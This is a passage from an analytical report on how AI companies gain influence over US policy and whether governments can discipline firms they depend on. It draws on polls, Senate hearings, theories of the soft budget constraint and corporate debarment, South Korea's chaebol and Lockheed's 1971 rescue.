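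Super PACs can raise their success rate by backing candidates who are certain to win. Fairshake, the largest cryptocurrency network, advertised a success rate of about 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent most of its general-election money on safe seats. Spending on likely winners does little to change who sits in Congress, but it can help a donor get a meeting later.

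Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that AI super PACs changed tactics after a backlash in both parties. Leading the Future had $34 million in late October and ended the campaign with just over $20 million. That month, Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Jobs, boards and previews of models

People also move between the companies and the government. David Sacks was a venture capitalist before he became the White House's AI adviser, and Michael Kratsios had been an executive at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Fortune reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had hired Dan Driscoll, a former Army Secretary, two months after he resigned. Hiring former officials gives a company people who know how a department works and whom to call. Critics worry that officials will favor a company they hope to join. Showing that an official did so would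 take evidence about particular decisions, beyond the fact that the company later hired them.

Some executives advise the government while keeping their company jobs. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security set up a 22-member board on AI safety and security, which included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia alongside academics and civil rights leaders. The Trump administration dismissed the department's advisory boards in January 2025, but the companies kept their access to officials. The day after his inauguration, Trump hosted OpenAI's Sam Altman at the White House to announce Stargate. In June 2025 the Army made four technology executives, including OpenAI's Kevin Weil and Meta's Andrew Bosworth, part-time officers so that they could advise it.

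A board has a published list of members, and this one included some of the companies' critics, but a private meeting has neither safeguard. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who has plenty of access himself, told Axios that policymakers should consult more than "one or two" chief executives about AI.

Since 2025 the most distinctive channel has been consultation before a model's release. Government testers need the developer's help to examine an unreleased model, so company staff and officials regularly discuss what the model can do and what safeguards it needs. The company knows far more about the model and can shape how officials think about its risks. But it is not obvious that the company controls these discussions, because it wants to release a product that officials can hold back. OpenAI faced government delays to a release in the summer of 2026.

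### Six Senate hearings

Congressional hearings are public, so researchers can study what companies tell legislators and what legislators repeat. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, then grouped passages of their testimony by theme.

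Three beliefs came up often: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies are building technology that promotes American values. Leach calls the last "AI nationalism". William Dally of Nvidia spoke of balancing security concerns against "preserving the U.S. lead". Rijul Gupta, who ran a company that detects faked videos, warned senators against "the Chinese model approach" to regulation and contrasted it with America's market-driven one. He objected that strict state control was foreign, not that it would make America lose the race.

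Of the senators Leach quotes, only Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, names China. He said that China wanted its AI to reinforce Communist Party values, and he asked how America could promote AI that strengthened "open markets, open societies, and democracy". Leach also quotes Amy Klobuchar on an "American way" of regulating and Cory Booker saying that no one could put the genie back in the bottle because AI was spreading globally, but neither statement, as quoted, is about China.

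Leach argues that senators took up these ideas after industry witnesses laid them out, but the quoted examples don't show that order. Coons spoke at the first hearing, while Dally testified at the third and Gupta at the fifth. Coons could have gotten the idea from another witness, from the 2021 report of Eric Schmidt's commission, or from his own work on foreign policy.

The witness list was also less one-sided than Leach suggests. Leach describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but the study lists only eight of the 21 simply as industry representatives. Leach places three researchers partly in the industry and says two other witnesses used to work in it. Several of these people were prominent critics of the companies, and most witnesses at the final hearing were former insiders with complaints. Only two witnesses, Altman and Dario Amodei, led frontier AI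 companies.

The hearings did not persuade the subcommittee's leaders to leave the companies unregulated. In September 2023 its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, proposed requiring developers of powerful models to have a licence, but Congress did not pass the plan. The hearings therefore show that companies had good access and that some of their language was common among senators, but they are weak evidence that testifying got the companies the policies they wanted.

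### What experts say about capture

Interviews can provide evidence about conversations that were never transcribed. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about what regulatory capture would look like in the United States and how companies might bring it about. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that emphasised some goals at the expense of others.

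Interviewees brought up agenda-setting, or steering which problems and solutions officials discuss, in 15 of the 17 interviews, and advocacy, such as lobbying, in 13. They mentioned the companies' hold over academic research, often through funding, in 10 interviews and the management of information that officials need in 9. Officials' deference to people of high status and the companies' influence on the media each came up in 7. The researchers recommended more technical expertise in government, independent funding for research, and stronger rules on transparency and ethics.

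The experts put agenda-setting ahead of lobbying, the channel with the best public records. If they are right, the quarterly lobbying disclosures miss much of the companies' influence. The argument that the United States is in a race with China is a good example of agenda-setting, because an official who accepts it will start by asking what would slow American companies down.

The counts show how many experts mentioned a channel, not how often companies used it or whether it worked. Seventeen experts are too few to represent the field, and people who study capture may be more inclined to see it. Neither interviews nor hearing transcripts can show what officials would have done without contact from the companies. Researchers would have better evidence of influence if they compared officials who had similar views but different amounts of contact with companies, or obtained drafts and correspondence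 from before and after a meeting.

### What the polls asked

Most Americans want their country to lead in AI, and most also want it to be careful. Some polls ask only about leadership, so people can support it without giving anything up. Examples are Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) and RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025). Other polls make people choose between speed and safety. They include a Gallup survey described in Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, a Fox News poll reported in Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025), and a Change Research poll reported in Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*.

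| Poll | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, spring 2025 | 2,000 adults | How important is it that the US be the world leader in AI, from 0 to 10? | 72% said 6 or more; 37% said 10 |
| Pew, June 2026 | 3,488 adults | How important is it that the US be the world's leader in developing AI? | 43% extremely or very; 34% somewhat; 22% not too or not at all |
| Gallup | US adults | Keep rules for safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible even with fewer rules? | 80% keep rules; 9% speed; 11% unsure |
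| Fox News, December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Develop AI carefully to manage risks, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China? | About 8 in 10 careful; 2 in 10 rapid |
| Change Research, April 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules even if that might give China the lead? | A majority for stricter rules |

Differences in wording explain much of the apparent disagreement between the polls. Gallup found that 79% thought it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Pew's figure for the importance of US leadership in AI was 43%, but it rises to 77% with the people who answered "somewhat" important.

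RAND's survey could support a headline about winning the AI race or one about oversight. RAND's first article on the survey concluded that the public broadly shared the White House's view of a race for dominance, although the survey had not asked what people would give up to win it. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reported that 78% chose 6 or more out of 10 when asked how important it was for "a responsible entity" to oversee the most capable AI systems.

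The questions that force a choice have their own flaws. Gallup asked about "maintaining" rules, which may have suggested to people that strong rules already existed. It also didn't ask which rules they meant, and few people oppose data security. Fox News gave a reason for each option, which is fairer, but a careful approach could mean many things. Change Research stated the drawback of stricter rules most bluntly, and a majority still chose them. Even with that wording, more Republicans supported regulation than opposed it. Change Research had also found in March 2025 that most voters wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress.

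People who favor caution don't seem to do so because they think the US lead is safe. In Pew's survey, 36% thought China was ahead in developing AI and only 12% thought the United States was. The Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt founded to continue his commission's work, sponsored Gallup's survey and had no obvious wish to play down the race.

The polls are good evidence that the argument hasn't persuaded most voters to give up safety rules in general, but much weaker evidence of how voters view particular laws, because few respondents would know the laws' details or costs.

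### Can the argument change minds?

One poll suggests that mentioning China has a sizeable effect on public views of AI policy. America's New Majority Project, led by former Republican House Speaker Newt Gingrich, asked people whether they preferred policies that limited rapid AI development or allowed it. At first, 66% preferred limits and 19% preferred allowing rapid development. After the project raised the threat of China becoming the world leader, support for limits fell to 50% and support for rapid development rose to 33%.

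The project asked the same people twice, the second time just after a warning about China. Some may have guessed which answer the pollster wanted, or changed their minds because they had thought about it longer. A comparison group that answered twice without hearing about China would have shown how much of the shift the warning caused. Respondents also heard no reply to the warning, though they would in a real campaign. Even after the warning, more respondents preferred limits to speed.

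Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran an experiment in 2018 and published it in 2019, with the results on China in the chapter *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. They told all participants that an AI arms race was beginning, with the United States and China investing billions. They then randomly assigned them to read one of three short news articles or nothing more. The first article quoted a security official who wanted heavy investment to stay ahead of China. The second quoted Elon Musk on the risk that an arms race could lead to catastrophic war. The third gave a similar warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

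Respondents then rated two statements. One supported more investment in military AI so that the United States would not fall behind, and the other supported cooperation with China to avoid an arms race. Americans weakly agreed with both, and their answers to the two were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). Only the Musk article changed opinion much, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%. The article about staying ahead of China had little effect.

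The two results are less contradictory than they look. Everyone in the experiment had already read about the arms race, so the article urging investment may have added little. That article also concerned military spending, while the Gingrich poll was about limits on AI in general. The experiment is better evidence about cause because participants were randomly assigned what to read. But it dates from 2018, when most Americans had never used a chatbot. Together, the two results suggest that many people don't have firm views on this trade-off and that a warning about either danger can sway some of them.

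### Quiet politics

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that voters' preferences matter less when voters aren't paying attention. He studied how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan set rules for corporate takeovers, and found that managers of large companies usually got the rules they wanted. Few voters cared about such a technical subject, so politicians had little to gain from mastering it and deferred to the managers' expertise. Much of the work on the rules took place in informal committees where managers were well represented. When an issue became prominent, politicians had to consider voters, and business lost much of its advantage.

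This explains how the race argument can persuade officials even when it fails to persuade the public. Culpepper would expect it to be most persuasive when officials decide the details of an export licence, the terms of a testing agreement or the choice of companies for a trade programme. On these matters, officials hear mostly from companies that know the subject well, and a warning about China gives officials a respectable reason to agree with them.

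The argument may also appeal more to officials than to the public to begin with. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between hypothetical AI policies with randomly varied features. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a policy that put safety ahead of innovation than one that did the reverse. This preference was weaker among people with high incomes, a good education and professional or managerial jobs, a description that fits most senior officials. But this group also favoured government authority over company self-regulation more strongly than others did, so its members weren't simply on the industry's side.

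The federal override of state laws drew public attention before the Senate dropped it from the 2025 budget bill. Data centres drew even more. Voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over them with helping Democrats win Congress. Data centres affect their neighbours' electricity bills and water, so people notice them more than they notice a testing agreement.

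Culpepper's theory doesn't fit AI perfectly. Presidents and executives make the race argument in speeches and on television, and some officials were pursuing a contest with China before any AI company asked them to. Only its use in particular decisions is quiet. The theory also predicts that the companies will lose influence as AI becomes more prominent, and the midterms are some evidence for that. The companies may keep more influence over matters that officials handle in secret for security reasons, since voters can't watch those.

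### Status or money

Many industries have bought access to officials without being national champions. Campaign Legal Center compares the AI companies with the oil, pharmaceutical and cryptocurrency industries, and thinks they followed cryptocurrency's example most closely. Cryptocurrency companies spent heavily on the 2024 election, and in 2025 Congress passed a law they wanted on dollar-backed digital coins. The government didn't depend on those companies for anything essential. AI companies and executives also gave millions of dollars to Trump's 2025 inauguration, and the centre believes they got policy influence in return. The centre may be right, but the administration also shared many of the companies' aims, and its officials would have wanted to meet the makers of ChatGPT even without the donations.

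Lobbying money is probably not the only thing that gets AI companies access to officials. Meta spends about five times as much on lobbying as OpenAI, yet it was not among the five companies that had agreed by May 2026 to let federal testers examine their models before release. Meta may not have wanted to join, so the comparison isn't conclusive. Anthropic is a better example, because it got urgent negotiations with the government after the Commerce Department restricted its models. Its models explain those talks better than its lobbying budget does, since a software company with the same budget but no frontier model would have had nothing comparable to discuss.

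The government's dependence on a company's technology, and its worry about that technology, seem to give the company access that money can't easily buy. Money still helps a company reach members of Congress who have no particular need for the company, and it pays for staff who can follow dozens of bills at once. Large companies usually have both advantages, which makes the effects hard to separate. A developer that fell behind technically but kept spending would be a cleaner test. If officials stopped returning its calls, that would show its earlier access had come mainly from its models.

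## What it means to discipline a champion

Disciplining a company means imposing a real penalty or change on it against its will. Officials who depend on a company's technology will usually listen to it, and they may also find it hard to punish. Critics of national champions often claim that a government can't discipline a company it relies on, but they don't all mean the same thing by this.

### Three meanings of "impossible"

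Some critics mean that the government lacks the legal power to discipline a champion. The United States has no licensing law for frontier AI developers, for example, so no agency can take away a developer's licence. Congress could change that by passing a licensing law.

Others mean that the government has the power but would hurt itself too much by using it. A navy can refuse to buy from a dishonest shipbuilder, but if nobody else builds submarines, it will go without them. The navy needs a second shipbuilder, and a new law wouldn't help.

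Officials may also not want to discipline a company, even when they have the power to do so and could bear the consequences. They may share the company's aims, hope for a job there, or value its donations. A new law or a second supplier will not change their minds, but voters can replace them.

When officials don't punish a national champion, they may depend on the company, or they may lack the power or the will to act. Looking at how the same officials treat a company they could easily replace can help distinguish these explanations. If they punish that company for the same offence, dependence is a likely reason for sparing the champion. If they spare both, they probably lack the power or the will.

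### Sanctions from least to most disruptive

| Sanction | Effect on the company's work |
|---|---|
| Fine | Almost none, unless it bankrupts the company |
| Monitor | An outsider inspects the company and reports to the government, which takes up staff time |
| Prosecution | The case distracts managers, and a conviction can cost the company licences or contracts |
| Loss of contracts | The company stops doing some or all of its government work |
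| Forced change of management | New people take over decisions throughout the company |
| Break-up | Staff, equipment and customers have to move into separate companies, as AT&T's did in 1984 |

This order ranks penalties by how much they disrupt the company's work, not by how much they hurt its owners. A large fine can cost shareholders far more than a monitor does. Where a forced change of management ranks depends on the company, because a steelworks can run much as before under a new boss, while a research laboratory might lose its best scientists when the old boss leaves.

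Officials can have personal reasons to prefer one sanction to another. Prosecutors who expect to compete for work as monitors one day, for example, have some reason to favor sanctions that include a monitor. *FCPA Sanctions* (Stevenson and Wagoner, 2011) cites one count in which 7 of 13 monitors appointed in foreign bribery cases had once worked at the Justice Department, which prosecutes such cases. It also quotes a federal judge's "outrage, that people get $50 million to be a monitor".

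### Money already spent

The Hungarian economist János Kornai named the soft budget constraint. He noticed in the 1970s that state-owned companies in socialist countries could lose money for years without closing, so their managers gave little attention to profit. Most explanations of why states kept covering the losses were political, such as fear of unemployment.

*Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) showed that it can happen even when the funder cares only about money. The argument follows, with an invented value of 1.5 for a finished project.

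1. A bank lends 1 to a project. The manager knows whether the project is good, but the bank doesn't.
2. A good project finishes on time and repays the loan with a profit. A poor one isn't finished when the money runs out and needs another 1.
3. The bank now knows that the project is poor. If it stops, it loses the 1 it has lent. If it lends again, it will have spent 2 and will get back 1.5, so it loses only 0.5.
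4. The bank lends again. The manager expected this from the start, so the threat of being cut off never discouraged the poor project.

The bank would have been better off committing in advance to refuse a second loan, but it can't, because when the time comes to decide, both sides gain from continuing. *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, Maskin and Roland, 2003) compares this with other commitment problems in economics, in which someone would benefit from making a binding promise but can't make one.

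Dewatripont and Maskin's solution is to divide the money among several lenders. A bank with nothing left to lend must bring in a second bank and promise it part of the return. The first bank then has less to gain from supervising the project, so it supervises less and the finished project is worth less. If the expected value falls below 1, nobody will pay to finish it, and managers with poor projects stop applying. This also discourages good projects that take a long time to pay off, which is a serious drawback in a field that depends on research.

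A government that has half-paid for a warship or a chip factory is in the same position as the single bank. Threatening to jail the manager may not help either, because, as Dewatripont and Maskin note, the threat isn't very credible if the project can't be finished without that person.

### Too big to jail

Prosecutors may hesitate to charge a company even when the government has no money at stake. A criminal conviction can ruin a company's ability to do business, which harms employees, customers and pensioners who did nothing wrong. Under Justice Department guidelines, prosecutors should consider these "collateral consequences" when they decide what to charge.

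Prosecutors often settle with a company instead of seeking a conviction. In a deferred prosecution agreement, they file charges but drop them later if the company pays and carries out agreed reforms. In a non-prosecution agreement, they don't file charges at all. Even Boeing, one of the government's main suppliers, has had a deferred prosecution agreement.

Brandon Garrett, a law professor, called his book on these settlements *Too Big to Jail*, adapting the phrase "too big to fail". According to the University of Virginia's *Law Professor’s Book Takes Government to Task for Going Easy on Corporations*, he found that the Justice Department had extended the idea beyond banks to drug companies, health care, gas and manufacturing. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Brandon Garrett on How Prosecutors Compromise With Corporations* summarizes his complaints that the biggest cases often end without a conviction,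 employees may go free, penalties may be light, and the promised reforms may change little. He concludes, according to The New York Review of Books, that the agreements have on the whole been ineffective.

Garrett built an archive of more than 2,000 federal corporate convictions because no official register existed, according to The New Rambler's *How Should Prosecutors Punish Corporate Criminals?* The complaint is that large companies escape conviction, and the government's dependence on them is only one possible reason. A company can be too big to jail without being a national champion, because a large company can also hire better lawyers and offer a larger settlement, and it has more innocent employees for prosecutors to worry about.

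### Too big to debar

American agencies can punish bribery by debarring a company, which bans it from new government contracts for up to three years. A ban by one agency normally applies to all of them. But Stevenson and Wagoner argue that officials depend too much on a few large contractors to use this power.

The Defense Department suspended or debarred contractors 898 times in 1987. Between 1990 and 2002, only one of the government's 43 largest contractors received either penalty, a suspension that lasted five days. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because there are far more small contractors than large ones, but one short suspension in thirteen years is very little when many of the 43 had repeatedly broken the law or engaged in misconduct.

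Stevenson and Wagoner's main example is BAE Systems, a British arms company that made 95% of its revenue from defence. In March 2010 it pleaded guilty in an American case over secret payments and paid a fine of about $400 million. American agencies awarded it more than $6 billion in contracts that fiscal year, though some of those awards probably came before the plea, since the year began in October 2009. Prosecutors had charged BAE with making false statements rather than with breaking the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the American law against bribing foreign officials. A bribery conviction would have triggered an automatic ban from public contracts in the European Union. It is less clear how the choice of charge affected BAE's American contracts, because Stevenson and Wagoner also list false statements among the grounds for debarment in the United States.

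A senior Justice Department official told the Senate that he didn't think the department ever wrote settlements to prevent debarment. But in its case against the German company Siemens, the department had told the court that it considered the risk of debarment when choosing the penalties.

Other countries seldom use debarment either. The OECD found only two debarments in 427 foreign bribery cases, according to Global Anticorruption Blog's *Is the “Too Big to Debar” Problem a Problem?* Some of the other 425 cases may have involved people or companies with no government contracts to lose.

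Some reasons to spare a company have nothing to do with its size. *Mandatory Debarment for FCPA Violations?*, by the law firm Sheppard Mullin, objects that debarment exists to protect the government from untrustworthy suppliers, not to add to the punishment for past crimes. On this view, a company that has dismissed the culprits and reformed itself should keep its contracts. The Justice Department also said that BAE's American subsidiary had no part in the conduct covered by the plea. These points are fair, but they would apply equally to small contractors, so they don't explain why the largest ones almost never lose contracts.

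A partial ban is one possible compromise. The government could exclude a company from some kinds of government work, or exclude one division from all of it, and still buy what it can't get elsewhere. The Global Anticorruption Blog calls such proposals interesting but suggests first asking what debarment is supposed to add to a fine. If the only problem is that fines are too low, a legislature could raise them.

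### Relying on the company for information

Investigating bribery abroad is slow and expensive, so the Justice Department encourages companies to report themselves in return for lighter penalties. When senators asked about mandatory debarment in 2010, the department replied that it might deter bribery but would give companies less reason to come forward. Officials were reluctant to use such a severe sanction partly because they needed the companies' cooperation.

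Stevenson and Wagoner instead expect fear of debarment to make more companies confess. Both views could be right. Suppose, for illustration, that a company that keeps quiet has a 10% chance of being caught.

- If the penalty is 100 for a company that is caught and 20 for one that confesses, silence costs 10 on average and the company keeps quiet.
- If debarment raises the penalty for being caught to 500, silence costs 50 and the company confesses.
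- If debarment is compulsory even for companies that confess, confessing costs 500 too, and the company keeps quiet again.

The department objected to compulsory debarment, while Stevenson and Wagoner's argument depends on leniency for those who confess. The incentive to confess depends on how much lighter the penalty is for those who do, so a severe sanction need not deprive the government of information if officials can waive it.

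The problem is harder when the government needs information about something legal, as it does when it tests unreleased AI models under voluntary agreements. A developer that resents a fine could cooperate as little as possible, and the testers might not know what they had missed. A legal duty to disclose would reduce this risk but not remove it, because testers would still have to know what to ask for.

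### A simple model of a credible threat

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. It concerns threats to stop a company's work. Officials will carry out such a threat only if

benefit of the sanction > share × monthly loss × months to replace the company.

The share is the fraction of an essential service that the company provides, and the monthly loss is what the country would lose each month if the whole service stopped. Suppose the benefit is 10, the monthly loss is 1 and a replacement takes 24 months.

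- A company with a 30% share costs 0.3 × 1 × 24 = 7.2 to remove. That is less than 10, so the threat is credible.
- A company with a 70% share costs 0.7 × 1 × 24 = 16.8. Officials would do more harm than good, and the company knows it.

The threat stops being credible at a share of 10 ÷ 24, or about 42%.

Most sanctions interrupt only part of a company's work, so the country's loss is the loss from a full stoppage multiplied by the fraction interrupted. For the company with a 70% share, a fine interrupts nothing, so the country loses about 0. A monitor who takes up 5% of the company's effort causes a loss of 0.05 × 16.8 = 0.84. If each sanction brought a benefit of 10, officials could use any that interrupted less than about 60% of the work. As a company's share grows, officials will therefore probably give up contract bans and break-ups first but keep fines, which is consistent with how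 BAE was treated.

In the model, a government could make its threat credible again by cutting the time needed to replace the company from 24 months to 12, which lowers the cost to 8.4. Keeping a second supplier in business might achieve this. Stevenson and Wagoner recommend buying from more companies for this reason.

Discipline is easier than the model suggests for several reasons. A ban on new contracts leaves existing ones running, so the government has time to find another supplier before it loses anything. Officials may also value punishment as a warning to other companies. Punishment also hurts the company, and a contractor that depends on the government for most of its revenue might give in before the government carries out its threat.

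Courts are reluctant to order break-ups even when nobody depends on the company, so the absence of one isn't always evidence for the model. A better test is to compare how officials treat companies they depend on with how they treat replaceable ones. The model also covers only the harm a sanction would cause, so it can't explain why officials would let off a company they could quickly replace.

### When the company has sunk the money

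In Dewatripont and Maskin's theory, the funder loses leverage because it has already spent its money. Raymond Vernon, an economist who studied multinational companies, described the reverse in his 1971 book *Sovereignty at Bay*, where the company loses leverage after it invests. A foreign mining company that could invest anywhere can demand low taxes before it builds a mine, but it can't move the mine afterward. Local people learn how to run the mine, the profits start to look excessive, and the government raises taxes or seizes it. Vernon called this the "obsolescing bargain".

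If Vernon is right, dependence can be temporary, and a government that waits will gain power over the company. Chile's nationalisation of its copper mines in 1971 seems to support him. But *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) reports that while the American company Anaconda got no compensation, Kennecott, also American, got nearly full compensation because it had built alliances inside Chile and abroad.

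The theory does worse outside mining. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, studied 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries. Bargaining power did affect the terms companies got, but it didn't steadily pass to the government. Where technology kept changing, power shifted very slowly and could move towards the company. Eden and colleagues describe a study of foreign carmakers in Mexico, which found that the government was strongest before the carmakers arrived. The companies' power grew once local suppliers and dealers depended on them, and the promise of newer technology kept the government interested.

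A frontier AI company has something in common with both the Chilean mines and the Mexican carmakers. Its data centres are as hard to move as a mine, and a government can tax them or cut off their electricity. But a model loses much of its value within a year or so, and officials want the next one, which only the company's researchers can build. In that respect the company is more like the carmakers. The comparison is loose because Vernon and Kobrin studied foreign companies in developing countries, and an American developer would find it much harder to leave the United States than a foreign investor would to leave Chile.

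### South Korea's bargain with its conglomerates

Alice Amsden, an economist who studied South Korean factories, thought that a government could create champions and still control them. *Asia's Next Giant* (Amsden 1989) defines discipline as penalizing poor performers and rewarding only good ones. This includes refusing further help to a company that has wasted earlier help, even if it has broken no law.

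Park Chung Hee, who ruled from 1961 to 1979, nationalised the banks soon after he took power. His government could then decide which companies got credit and at what interest rate. Amsden's *East Asia's Challenge* (The American Prospect, 1990) compares inflation-adjusted rates. Borrowers on the informal market paid 15 to 20 percent, important companies paid about a quarter of that at the banks, and the most favoured companies got foreign loans at rates below zero.

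In return, the companies had to meet export targets negotiated with officials. Exports were a good test because foreign buyers had no reason to favour a Korean company. The test was imperfect because cheap government finance often more than covered trading companies' losses on exports. The government also capped many prices at home, and anyone who illegally moved $1 million or more out of the country faced at least ten years in prison and possibly execution.

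Park's government usually let at least two companies into each industry, so it could replace one that failed. In the 1960s a carmaker called Shinjin sold more cars in South Korea than Hyundai did. When Shinjin went bankrupt in the 1970s, the government transferred its holdings to Daewoo. The country's largest cement producer also went bankrupt, and the government gave its plants to another conglomerate, Ssangyong. The owners lost their businesses while the factories kept running. In terms of the model, a government can impose a severe sanction even on a large company if it can replace the owners without stopping production.

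Amsden admitted that the system was corrupt. The government usually gave failed companies to its friends, most of whom had probably needed a rescue themselves. She argued that they generally performed well anyway, based on detailed studies of about 35 enterprises. Those studies are good evidence that many subsidized companies were efficient, but weaker evidence that fear of the government made them so, because the companies also had to compete abroad and with one another.

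Kang (2002) gives a less flattering account in *Bad Loans to Good Friends*, arguing that bribes and political donations were extensive throughout the years of fast growth and that politics shaped policy more than economics did. Amsden lists the Kukje conglomerate among the badly managed groups that the government punished, but many Koreans believed that President Chun Doo-hwan had it dismantled in 1985 because its chairman had given too little money to causes Chun favoured. Either way, the government was able to destroy a major conglomerate. But if the popular explanation is right, Kukje's fate taught other companies to pay the president rather than run their factories better.

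### Whether South Korea kept control

The conglomerates, known as chaebol, became much larger relative to the economy. By Amsden's own figures, the combined sales of the ten largest rose from 32.8% of gross national product in 1979 to 67.4% in 1984. These percentages overstate the ten companies' share of the country's output, because sales count the same goods more than once when companies sell parts to each other.

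The government was slow to respond. It passed a competition law but approved all but two of 1,172 merger applications in the early 1980s. It also began selling the banks, its main source of leverage. To stop the chaebol from taking them over, it limited most shareholders to 8% of a bank, but many people believed that the conglomerates gained control of some banks anyway. An attempt to merge the carmakers soon collapsed, but the government forced through other mergers, including some that cut the number of shipping companies from about sixty to fifteen. It also kept some informal influence over lending.

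Amsden blamed financial liberalization for much of the growing concentration and thought it might be better to leave major financial decisions with the government, especially now that it was elected. That is plausible, since a government that no longer controls credit can't threaten to withhold it. But her own history suggests the state had started to lose control of the chaebol before liberalization. In the late 1970s, while the state still owned the banks, generous subsidies for heavy industry made it harder for officials to keep the chaebol out of new businesses. Park's methods had worked partly by making successful companies bigger, which also made them harder to control.

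American AI companies raise most of their money from private investors, so Washington never had the control over credit that Park had. It would have to rely more on contracts, export permission, the courts and access to electricity.

Morck and Yeung (2018) conclude from East Asia's experience that rapid early growth makes some families very rich, and that lasting prosperity then requires political institutions strong enough to curb their power. South Korea's institutions had mixed success. After the country became a democracy, prosecutors and courts became more willing to act against powerful people, and many members of the elite, including Chun and his successor, Roh Tae-woo, went to jail over corruption, as Kang recounts in *Crony Capitalism*. Daewoo, which had taken over Shinjin's business, collapsed under its debts in 1999. The government let it break apart, and General Motors bought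 most of its car business. Courts have also imprisoned heads of chaebol, including Lee Jae-yong, now Samsung's chairman, while their companies kept operating.

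## Aerospace champions: Lockheed, Boeing, Airbus and SpaceX

The American and European governments buy large aircraft and rockets from very few companies, some of which have committed serious offences. The governments have disciplined these companies mainly through courts, contracts and the terms of government aid. Four cases test the prediction that a government will still fine a company it depends on but avoid sanctions that interrupt the company's work.

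### Lockheed's rescue

In 1971 Lockheed, the largest American defence contractor, was running out of cash. According to GAO's *Guidelines For Rescuing Large Failing Firms And Municipalities* (1984), a study by Congress's auditors, the company had underestimated the cost of returning to the airliner market with its L-1011 TriStar. Settling disputes with the Pentagon over military contracts cost it another $484 million over several years. Then Rolls-Royce, the British maker of the TriStar's engines, went into receivership.

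The Nixon administration asked Congress to guarantee up to $250 million of bank loans to Lockheed. Supporters warned that its bankruptcy would cost 60,000 jobs, disrupt military supplies and leave only two American makers of large airliners. The jobs figure was Lockheed's own estimate, according to Time's *The Lockheed Bailout Battle*. Aerospace workers organised a boycott of Wisconsin cheese and beer to pressure William Proxmire, the Wisconsin senator who led the opposition. The House approved the guarantee by 192 to 189 and the Senate by 49 to 48, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 92nd Congress*.

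The Pentagon didn't think it depended on Lockheed very much. Its second-in-command, David Packard, testified for the guarantee but told senators that Lockheed's failure would be "troublesome" rather than a "disaster", as Time reported. Competitors were already deciding which parts of the company they might buy. Packard thought saving jobs was a better reason to make an exception.

US Congress' *Emergency Loan Guarantee Act* (1971) attached strict conditions:

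- Lockheed had to pay a fee for the guarantee, and the government had to seek enough collateral to cover it.
- The company could not normally pay dividends on its common stock while it owed guaranteed money.
- A board made up of the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission could inspect its records and block sales of assets.
- If imprudent management had caused the trouble, the board had to demand new managers before it guaranteed a loan.

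Lockheed's guaranteed borrowing peaked at $245 million in 1974. The company and its banks ended the arrangement in October 1977, and the Treasury made a profit of $30.5 million, according to *Implementation of the Emergency Loan Guarantee Act* (Staats, 1978). The profit doesn't prove that the government charged enough for the risk it took. It had no similar loans from which to estimate that risk, and GAO thought that a fee high enough to cover it would have drained the borrower of cash.

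GAO also concluded that the rescue removed a basic obstacle to later ones, including those of New York City and the carmaker Chrysler. Such a precedent can soften the budget constraint of companies that have not yet asked for help. But the one-vote margin gave other companies little reason to feel safe. A year earlier, opposition had blocked a proposed guarantee for Penn Central, the country's largest transport company, which then went bankrupt. The government let the company fail but still needed its railway, and later spent about $7 billion to keep trains running in the region it had served, under a new company called Conrail.

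### Bribery while the state was guarantor

In 1975 and 1976 investigators revealed that Lockheed had bribed foreign officials to win sales. Proxmire wanted the company to repay its guaranteed loans on a fixed timetable, so that the government would not have to choose in 1978 between extending the guarantee and bankrupting Lockheed. *Current Assessment of Lockheed's Financial Situation* (Albrecht, 1976) includes the reply of Treasury Secretary William Simon, who chaired the guarantee board. Simon condemned the bribes but said that a strict timetable would be like trying to squeeze "blood out of a turnip" and would probably bankrupt the company sooner.

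The government now had a financial interest in Lockheed's foreign sales. Simon's board made the company stop the bribes and certify every month that it was following its new rules. The board also considered treating any further bribe as a default. Although a prosecutor would have wanted the names of everyone who had taken money, the board did not ask for them because it thought it could judge Lockheed's ability to repay without them.

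Lockheed's chairman, Daniel Haughton, and its president, Carl Kotchian, resigned over the scandal in February 1976. Simon welcomed the change but didn't claim to have ordered it. Lockheed kept working for the Pentagon. Japan, which had other suppliers to choose from, dropped tentative plans to buy $650 million worth of patrol aircraft, according to Time.

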